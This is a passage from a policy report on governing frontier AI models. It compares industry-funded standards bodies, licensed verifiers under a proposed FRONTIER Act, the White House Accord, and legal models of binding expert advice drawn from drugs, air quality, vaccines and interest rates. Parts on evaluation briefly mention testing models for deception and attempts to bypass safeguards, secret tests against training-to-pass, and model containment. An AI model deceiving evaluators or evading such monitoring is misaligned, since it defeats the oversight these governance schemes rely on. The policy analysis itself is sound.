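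Anthropic was open about the change, and outsiders may learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old pledge, but anyone who had relied on the pledge could do nothing when the company withdrew it. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for these exceptions. The heads of the companies have asked for such a rule but disagree about who should enforce it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary reviews.

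### Hassabis's standards body

In April 2026, a contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Google adopted the structure in June, and Hassabis then set out his own version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

He proposes an American Standards Body under federal oversight, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of its money, because it would need to hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing. The body would set thresholds on a list of benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Other models would be exempt.

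Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later create its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months. Once the process had proved effective, only models that passed could be deployed in the United States.

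Once the tests became compulsory, the voluntary review would become an approval regime. The same body would run the evaluation, decide which models counted as frontier models and set the pass mark. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready for this, or whether the government could overrule a pass. Setting the pass mark is largely a value choice, and a board that depends on industry money seems poorly suited to make it. Congress could keep the rest of the plan and have an elected or publicly appointed authority set the mark.

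A benchmark threshold might well catch Wren, which a compute threshold would miss. But someone would have to run the benchmarks, and Wren's developer might prefer not to. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to attract companies. It may attract a start-up looking for investors, but probably not a company that wants to avoid a 30-day review.

He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This would address the problem behind Anthropic's change of policy, since no company would have to stop alone. But competitors who agree to delay their products could face antitrust claims, so the body would probably need explicit legal protection.

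Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The administration's main public steps since then, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force, do not create such a body.

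### FINRA's powers and record

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes rules for brokers, licenses them, monitors trading for manipulation and settles disputes. It can also fine or expel members. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business.

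The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA closely. It reviews proposed rules, can change existing ones, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI standards body would need an equally competent supervisor. The obvious candidate, CAISI, still relies on voluntary submissions.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, its own special review committee reported that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud from at least five sources, years before the fraud collapsed. SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997, so this weakness was not unique to private regulators. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had misconduct records. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44%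 of those were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA does publish the disciplinary records that made this study possible, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

FINRA is also an imperfect model for AI because it has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm pays for much of its budget. If six developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its income, and a threat by one to withdraw would be serious. Compulsory fees would reduce this danger. Another difference is that FINRA enforces many well-understood rules, such as the ban on stealing customers' money, while an AI body would have to decide what counts as safe when safety tests were still unreliable.

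American constitutional law limits how much power a private body can have. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, FINRA had tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and the firm would probably have closed before that review. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had passed. The judges thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body may not wield so much government power without supervision. They did not stop FINRA's proceedings or rule on whether FINRA's whole structure was lawful.

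An AI standards body could face the same challenge if its refusal kept a model off the market. The government could answer that delaying one model is far less drastic than closing a company, though this may not be true for a start-up with only one model. The court's remedy would not work well here, because letting the developer release the model while an agency reviewed the refusal would defeat the purpose of refusing. A safer design would have the private body recommend a refusal and a government official quickly make the binding decision to confirm or reject it.

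### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on several competing private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that the Under Secretary finds adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

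Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. These companies have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and over the previous three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need only a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework, whereas the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The verifier's judgment is much more useful, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

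The developer chooses and hires the verifier. The bill lets the developer pay for the yearly audits but forbids making the payment depend on the result. It does not specify who pays a licensed verifier, and it leaves rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would also check how the company used its models internally. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold a bad report. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days. If the verifier concluded that new evidence overturned an earlier finding, it would have to report that within seven days. A company could release a model without waiting for the next report, unless the Under Secretary demanded an extra assessment.

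The standard for these reports closely resembles the simple rule for release. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Because the standard weighs benefits against risk, verifiers could disagree about values as well as facts. If the average estimate of p for Heron is 1.75%, its expected harm is $875 million. A verifier that valued Heron's benefits at $2 billion would find the risk acceptable and one that valued them at $500 million would not, so Heron's developer would naturally hire the first.

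After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to decide whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary receives its opinion. A company that refuses access or fails to report can be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no direct penalty for ignoring the verifier's recommendations, and it leaves the rules on when correction is compulsory to later regulations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

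After a verifier's warning, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders covering a model's development, release or internal use. The orders would last up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5, but he would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the order. The government might try to avoid these rules by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

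The bill's future is uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Politico reported that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

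### The White House Accord and California's registry

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and assign an independent board committee to oversee the controls and ensure that problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

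The accord could improve a company's internal discipline, because an engineer whose warning is ignored could take it to the auditors. But the auditors assess whether the controls operate "as intended", and controls that work as the company intended may still be too weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together, but they could all pass their audits and still accept very different levels of risk.

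California's AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. The registry would help customers find out who an auditor is. Unlike a licence under the FRONTIER Act, enrolment would not show that anyone had judged the auditor's methods adequate.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new auditing or verification duties on developers. It would therefore override a state law that made developers hire auditors, but might leave in place a registry that imposed duties only on auditors. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

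### Capture, evaluator-shopping and barriers to entry

The main argument for industry-funded bodies is that they can pay for scarce skills and change their tests quickly. They can match salaries that governments cannot, although Britain's AISI has recruited well without doing so. Hassabis's quarterly revisions would be very hard for an agency that had to consult the public on each one.

The same dependence on industry creates the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Developers could threaten to cut a body's funding, or help to write tests that their own models pass. The independent board members and secret tests that Hassabis proposes would help, but he does not call for an independent majority on the board, which seems an important omission. Compulsory fees, set by law for several years at a time, would protect the budget better than annual contributions.

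Competing verifiers create a different problem, because a developer can look for the most lenient one. An experiment in India suggests that this danger is serious but can be reduced. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of a model.

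The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an old one, which is similar to the repeated measurements, but it does not include random assignment. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it. Fathom sees this as the way to make verifiers accountable for real outcomes. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its customers for years before anything exposed it. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. This may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it makes careful supervision by the Under Secretary more important. Assigning verifiers at random from a licensed pool, with fees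 from a common fund, would probably help more than any rule on conflicts of interest.

Established companies could also use an industry body to keep out competitors. If a review cost $10 million, it would add 0.1% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 10% to the costs of one that spends $100 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes an argument that tying the rules to large investments leaves smaller innovators free to build. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier for a similar reason.

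Exemptions based on spending protect entrants but reduce safety somewhat. Wren's developer would escape verification even if Wren could do nearly everything that Heron can, and the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. A benchmark threshold would cover Wren, but might make a small company pay for an expensive review. The body could base its fees on revenue, so that Wren's developer would pay little for the same tests. Open-weight developers would still struggle to meet any requirement to fix flaws after release, although they could argue for different rules through the seats that Hassabis reserves for open-source representatives.

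## How far expert advice binds ministers and regulators

A government that wants expert advice on frontier models but keeps the final decision has to settle what happens when a minister and the experts disagree. Existing laws on medicines, illegal drugs, air pollution, vaccines and interest rates give five different answers. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Optional advice: the authority may ask experts and may ignore the answer.
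- Duty to consult: the authority must ask before it decides but may reject the advice.
- Comply or explain: the authority must follow the advice or publish its reasons for departing from it.
- Duty to implement: the authority must carry out any advice that meets certain legal conditions.
- Expert decision: the expert body decides, and the government can override it only in an emergency.

An alert from the EU's scientific panel is near the weak end, because the Commission may leave it unanswered.

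### Optional advice: the FDA's committees

Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA can consult a committee of outside specialists and some representatives of patients, consumers or industry. The committee usually votes, nearly always in public, but FDA regulations leave the final decision to the agency's Commissioner. Since 2007 the FDA has had to summarise its reasons if it approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee.

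The best-known case of the FDA rejecting its advisers' view is its approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested the drug did not work. It later analysed more of the data and found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

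In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The FDA had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid was enough. Three committee members resigned, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes the outrage partly to how rare such disagreements are, and reports only six approvals after a negative vote between 2017 and 2022.

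The FDA in effect changed the question after the vote. A ministry could do the same with a frontier model. It could ask a panel whether Heron can break into corporate networks, be told that it can, and then approve its release by arguing that the developer's monitoring will catch misuse, a claim the panel never considered.

### What the FDA's voting record shows

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 advisory committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was more restrictive. The FDA disagreed with the committee more often when the committee itself was divided.

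Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied all 409 meetings of the FDA's committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 88% of the votes they could compare. One of the study's authors, Aaron Kesselheim, had resigned from the committee on aducanumab, but the counts come from public records that anyone can check. For new drugs, the FDA's decisions matched the votes as follows:

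| Committee's vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals leave out eight votes that the committees themselves later replaced.

The studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is more cautious than its advisers largely because the researchers waited different lengths of time after the votes. One year after the votes in the table, 22 drugs with a favourable vote still lacked approval, while eight with an unfavourable vote had it. The FDA was the more cautious side in 22 of these 30 disagreements, or 73%, close to the figure Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 the balance had reversed, with 20 drugs approved after unfavourable votes and only five still unapproved after favourable ones.

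Many of those 20 approvals probably did not overrule the advisers. The median time from an unfavourable vote to approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable one, so companies often had time to produce new evidence. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to review it, and only eight drugs had a second vote. The FDA also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the trial results that the advisers had wanted to see first.

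The FDA can also be slow to act against products already on sale. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, Zhang and colleagues looked at 27 meetings about safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals. The FDA was less strict than the committee in 12 cases, usually because it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed the FDA more time to act and covered only drugs, found agreement in 23 of 26 safety votes. The samples are small, but they suggest the FDA often acts eventually. A frontier model could reach the end of its commercial life during a year's delay.

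A high rate of agreement does not show that the advice influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the agency, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may set up a meeting to favour the answer it wants. The wording of the question can also affect the vote.

The FDA also largely chooses which questions to send to its advisory committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets the decline as strategic. Daval and colleagues mention more innocent possible explanations, such as the cost of preparing meetings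 and disruption from the pandemic.

The FDA can keep its rate of agreement with its advisers steady while consulting them about fewer and fewer drugs. A ministry could, for example, make 50 decisions on AI models and consult its panel only on the ten where it expects support. If the panel agrees on nine, the ministry can advertise a 90% agreement rate even though it never consulted the panel on the other 40.

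### Duty to consult: Britain's drugs council

Britain divides illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, which determine the maximum penalties. Under section 2 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, the Home Secretary may ask Parliament to change the list only after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs or on the Council's recommendation. Both Houses must then approve the change. The section does not require the Home Secretary to follow the Council's advice or give reasons for rejecting it. The Act also allows temporary bans, with a shorter consultation in urgent cases.

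In July 2007 the government asked the council to review cannabis, which had been in class C since 2004. The council reported in 2008, and most members wanted to leave it there. The government moved it back to class B in January 2009, raising the maximum prison sentence for possession from two years to five. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, argued that stronger varieties might damage mental health and that the government should err on the side of caution while this was in doubt. The council had considered the same uncertainty and thought the stricter class unjustified. The government and the council therefore disagreed at least partly about how to act under uncertainty, which evidence alone could not settle. The council's chair, David Nutt, lost his post later that year after criticising the decision.

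In March 2023 the council advised against putting nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, under the Act. It thought the penalties would be disproportionate to the harm and that controls could obstruct legitimate uses such as medicine and catering. The government nevertheless made the gas a class C drug that November, citing antisocial behaviour as well as health. The council had found little evidence of antisocial behaviour beyond littering, so the disagreement was partly about facts. Under a duty to consult, a minister can reject a factual finding as freely as a policy preference.

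In both cases ministers were stricter than their advisers. That may not hold for AI, because a Home Secretary gains little politically from being lenient on drugs, whereas a technology minister may want to please companies and investors. The duty to consult is still worth having because it let the experts put their view on record before Parliament voted, so anyone could see that ministers had rejected it. But the duty applies only to changes in the list of controlled drugs, so a minister can leave a dangerous drug uncontrolled without consulting anyone. An equivalent AI law would have to make clear that allowing a release also requires consultation.

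### Comply or explain: the American air quality committee

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the limits every five years, but the EPA's Administrator decides what they should be. If a proposed or final limit differs from CASAC's advice "in any important respect", a provision in the U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (2015) requires the agency to publish its reasons. A court can reverse a decision it finds arbitrary or capricious.

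In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine soot at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its scientific advisory committee, CASAC, had pressed for a lower one. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained why 15 micrograms would protect the public, given the risks of short exposures and the evidence of illness from long ones. The court did not choose a new limit. According to McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA's 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS*, it left the old rule in force so that people would keep some protection in the meantime. The EPA did not adopt a limit of 12 micrograms until 2012.

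The EPA fared better in court over ozone. In 2008 it set the main limit at 0.075 parts per million, although CASAC had recommended 0.060 to 0.070. Lazarus (2013) notes that CASAC was unanimous and had described the evidence for going no higher than 0.070 as overwhelming. The EPA replied that a limit below 0.075 would bring significant further benefits only if ozone caused harm at concentrations well below those in the key laboratory studies, which it was not prepared to assume. The D.C. Circuit upheld the main limit in *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The judges could not tell whether CASAC had found that people would be harmed at 0.070 or had judged that a lower limit would give a better margin of safety, and they deferred to the EPA on the margin of safety.

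The court did send back a separate ozone limit meant to protect things other than human health, such as plants. The EPA had accepted CASAC's view that ozone over a whole season was the best measure for plants, but then used the eight-hour measure designed for people. Oren concludes in *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* that an agency may disagree with its advisers but must give a rational explanation.

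The procedure can protect a decision after the government changes. In 2020 CASAC was divided over the soot limit, and the EPA under President Trump kept it at 12. Under President Biden, a committee with mostly new members agreed unanimously that the limit should be lower, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9, in the middle of the range that the majority favoured. After Trump returned to office, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the new rule, and the court refused in June 2026 (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA*). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program describes the ruling as a refusal to let the government change a rule without a valid procedure. The EPA can still try to relax the limit, but it would have to start a new rulemaking and answer CASAC's advice in public.

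### Duty to implement: England's vaccination committee

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises British governments on vaccines. In England, some of its advice has been binding since 2009. Regulation 2, headed *Obligation on the Secretary of State to ensure implementation of JCVI recommendations*, requires the Health Secretary to arrange, "so far as is reasonably practicable", for the National Health Service to carry out a recommendation that meets five conditions. It must:

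- concern a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one;
- come from the JCVI itself and not from a subcommittee;
- answer a question that the Health Secretary referred to it;
- rest on an assessment that shows the vaccination is cost-effective;
- not concern vaccination for travel or work.

According to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009* (2009), ministers had previously been free to reject recommendations from the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation but had always accepted them. The regulations gave people a legal right to the vaccinations that the committee recommended for them.

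The conditions leave ministers some control. In March 2014 the JCVI recommended vaccinating babies against meningitis B, provided the government could buy the vaccine at a cost-effective price. The government and the manufacturer took a year to agree on a price, and vaccination started in September 2015. Ministers can also keep an issue out of the scheme by not referring it.

A decision by the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) not to recommend a vaccine is not binding. *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination*, an article on how the committee works, calls all its decisions outside the regulations "merely advisory". In September 2021 the JCVI declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because the health benefit to them was only marginally greater than the known risks. It suggested that ministers ask the chief medical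 officers about wider effects, such as missed schooling. Ten days later the chief medical officers supported vaccination, and the government went ahead. This was a sensible division of labour, because the JCVI kept to the question it was best equipped to answer. But it also shows that ministers can seek a second opinion when the first is not binding.

### Expert decision: the Monetary Policy Committee

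The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee goes further than any of these bodies, because it sets interest rates itself. The *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the Bank the goal of price stability, but the Treasury defines that goal at least once a year and must publish the definition, which is currently 2% inflation. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints four of the committee's nine members. The committee must announce its decisions promptly and publish how each member voted. A Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote, according to a Bank of England summary of the Act.

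In August 2023 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised the interest rate to 5.25%, although high mortgage costs were already unpopular and a general election was due within eighteen months. Six members voted for the increase, two wanted a larger one and one wanted none. Ministers could criticise the decision but could not ordinarily reverse it.

The Treasury can direct monetary policy in an emergency. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a legal study, counts four Treasury powers to direct the Bank, including a general power that the 1998 Act bars it from using on monetary policy. Section 19 of the Act provides a separate reserve power for monetary policy, which the Treasury can use if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. It must first consult the Governor. Its order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary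 breaks, unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury is not known to have ever used the power.

Critics objected that the arrangement gave responsibility to "unelected technocrats", according to a Bank of England paper on the history of its objectives. The objection would be stronger if the committee also chose the inflation target, but the Treasury sets it, so voters who think 2% is too strict can still blame a minister.

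### The same advice about Heron under each rule

Suppose Heron's developer needs a minister's permission to release it. An expert panel estimates the probability of a serious attack at 0.5% to 3% and recommends against release, but the minister wants to allow it. The table shows roughly what would happen if an AI law copied each of the five models. The details would depend on the country's courts and other laws.

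| Rule | What the minister may do | What the minister must publish | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | Release Heron, or never ask the panel | Only what other laws require | Whether the release was lawful and rational |
| Duty to consult | Release Heron after considering the advice | The decision, but not necessarily reasons | Also whether the consultation was genuine |
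| Comply or explain | Release Heron and give reasons | Reasons for every important departure from the advice | Also whether the reasons are adequate |
| Duty to implement | Release Heron only if the advice fails a legal condition | Only what the law adds | Whether the advice met the conditions and the minister obeyed it |
| Expert decision | Override the panel only in an emergency | The emergency order, laid before Parliament | Whether the panel and the minister stayed within their powers |

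Under comply or explain, whether a minister's decision to reject advice survives in court depends largely on which part of the advice the minister rejects. The minister might accept the panel's estimate but write that hospitals need Heron's help so badly that a risk of up to 4% is acceptable. A court would probably let this stand, because the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. If the minister instead claimed that Heron could not break into real networks, the court would expect the minister to account for the thirteen successful tests out of twenty. An explanation that ignored them would probably fail, as the EPA's did with soot.

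The ozone case suggests that the panel should also separate its findings from its preferences. If it writes only "do not release", the minister can present any disagreement as one about values. It would do better to state its estimate of the risk and its confidence in that estimate, then say separately that it would not accept a risk above 1%. The minister could then overrule the 1% limit but would need evidence to reject the estimate.

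A duty to implement would need conditions as precise as those for vaccines. A law might make the advice binding if the whole panel had used approved tests and found a risk above a limit that Parliament had set. The law would also have to specify which part of the panel's range to compare with the limit. If the limit were 1%, the advice would bind the minister if the law used the average of the range, which could be 1.75%, but not if it used the bottom, which is 0.5%. Every frontier model should go to the panel automatically, because otherwise a minister could avoid binding advice by never asking for it.

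If the panel made the decision itself, the minister would still need some emergency power. For example, hackers might be attacking the country's hospitals when Heron was the best available defence. An order like the one in section 19 would let the minister release Heron at once, subject to Parliament's later approval. But if the release included the model's weights, Parliament could not undo it by letting the order lapse. An emergency power over AI should therefore allow only releases the government can reverse, such as access through the developer's servers.

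### Advice that binds only when it restricts

A law could make expert advice binding when it opposes a model's release but let the minister reject advice to release. A model would then need the support of both the experts and the minister. The vaccination rules work the other way, binding the minister when the committee recommends providing a vaccine but not when it recommends against one. Patients fear that the government will withhold vaccines to save money, whereas with frontier models the greater worry might be that a minister gives in to a developer.

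The argument for binding restrictions is that two checks catch more dangerous models than one. Suppose the panel and the minister would each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, but 19% of safe models (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) are rejected, nearly twice as many as with one check. That trade-off may be justified for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but much less so for a model that the developer can switch off.

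It is generous to assume that the panel and the minister err independently, because they will tend to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same misleading test. If they always agree, the second check catches nothing. The rule would help most when the minister knows that the model is dangerous but wants to release it anyway.

The FDA's record is a rough guide to the effects of making expert advice binding. If unfavourable votes had bound the FDA, the 20 drugs it approved after such votes would have needed another vote before approval. Aducanumab would probably have stayed off the market unless the committee had changed its mind. But patients would have waited longer for any useful drugs among the 20, and some of the second votes would only have confirmed what new trials had already shown.

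A more serious objection is that a binding "no" lets the panel decide how much risk to accept, which is a political choice. Fear of blame might also make its members too cautious. Parliament could answer much of this objection by setting a limit on risk. The panel's advice would then bind only when its estimate of the risk exceeded the limit, and members who disliked the limit could say so without stopping the release.

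It is also not always clear which option is the restrictive one. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already use to find intruders in their computer networks would restrict the developer, but it could expose the hospitals to attack and so might not reduce risk. The law could make advice binding only before a model's first release, and afterwards require the authority to follow the advice or explain why it has not. This would avoid sudden shutdowns, but the figures on the FDA's safety measures suggest that an authority may then act too slowly against a product already in use.

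Finally, a one-sided rule does not stop a minister from blocking a safe model to punish its developer, because the minister could ignore a panel's finding that the model was safe enough. Some people suspected this motive when the US government suspended Fable 5, but the evidence is inconclusive. Combining the two rules would address much of this problem. A finding of excessive risk would bind the minister, and a minister who withheld a model that the panel had cleared would have to publish reasons that a court could review.

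### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Monetary Policy Committee's authority depends partly on people being able to judge its work. It sets interest rates several times a year, and anyone can compare inflation with the target. An AI panel would get much less feedback. If it blocked Heron, nobody would learn whether an attack would have followed, and if it cleared Heron and nothing happened, nobody could tell whether the risk had been 3% or 0.5%. This would make it harder to notice if the panel was consistently too strict or too lenient, which is a reason to be more cautious about giving it the final decision.

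The older schemes also had more time. CASAC works in five-year cycles, and its advice stayed relevant through years of litigation because the pollutant and the limit stayed much the same. If a court ruled on Heron three years after its release, the model would already be obsolete. Under comply or explain, a minister who rejects the advice should therefore have to publish the reasons early enough for someone to ask a court to pause the release before it happens.

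Publishing reasons is harder for AI than for drugs. The FDA's committees can discuss nearly all their evidence openly, because knowing how a trial went does not make a drug more dangerous. A full explanation of why Heron probably could not shut down a power grid might reveal what attackers still need. A minister could give a court the complete reasons and publish a summary, but outsiders would have to trust that the summary was fair.

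Binding advice on AI models would also affect different people from binding advice on vaccines. The vaccination regulations mostly commit the government to spending its own money, so no company loses a product because the JCVI's advice is binding. A binding "do not release" would keep a company's product off the market, and the company would reasonably expect to see the evidence and answer it first. The panel would then need hearings, lawyers and rules of procedure, which would effectively make it a regulator.

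A national ban is also harder to enforce on an AI model than on a drug. When a British Home Secretary bans a drug, customs officers can seize it at the border, though some will get through. If Heron's developer published the weights abroad after Britain refused to approve the model, people in Britain could download them within hours.

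## What a classifying body should publish about its methods

The judges in the ozone case deferred to the EPA partly because they could not tell how CASAC had arrived at its recommendation. A panel that classified frontier models would invite the same problem if it published only its conclusions. To check a classification, a minister, a court, a developer or a rival expert needs to know eight things:

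- Category definitions: what a model must be able to do, and with how much help, to count as "high cyber". Without a definition, a developer cannot predict its model's category and nobody can show that the panel got it wrong.
- Admissible evidence: whether the panel accepts the developer's own tests, unpublished studies, incident reports or secret intelligence. Two panels that admit different evidence can disagree without either making a mistake.
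- Rules for combining evidence: what the panel does if, for example, a model scores badly in tests but has helped someone carry out a real attack. A panel without a rule can stress whichever result supports the conclusion it prefers.
- Test conditions: the version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts, because each can change the score.
- Uncertainty: the range of values that fit the results, because a score near a threshold may not show which side the model is on.
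- Votes and dissents: how many members agreed, and what the others thought. In the dioxin dispute, a "consensus" turned out to mean four pathologists out of seven.
- Interests: who pays the members and the testers, so that readers can look harder at judgement calls that favour the payer.
- Conditions for revision: what would make the panel look again, because a developer can change a model the day after its classification.

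Developers already publish some of this. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the dangers it prepares for in advance. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Because the criteria are public, outsiders could object, for instance, that "measurable" leaves out dangers for which nobody has built a good test. OpenAI also separates provisional findings from final ones. In its first warning about Astra, for example, it said that it had not yet classified the model as critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

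The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI cannot be enforced until its terms are defined. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that his group defines a major AI-enabled terrorist attack by the same casualty and damage figures as some frontier AI laws, so its findings are easy to compare with the legal categories.

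### How IARC turns evidence into groups

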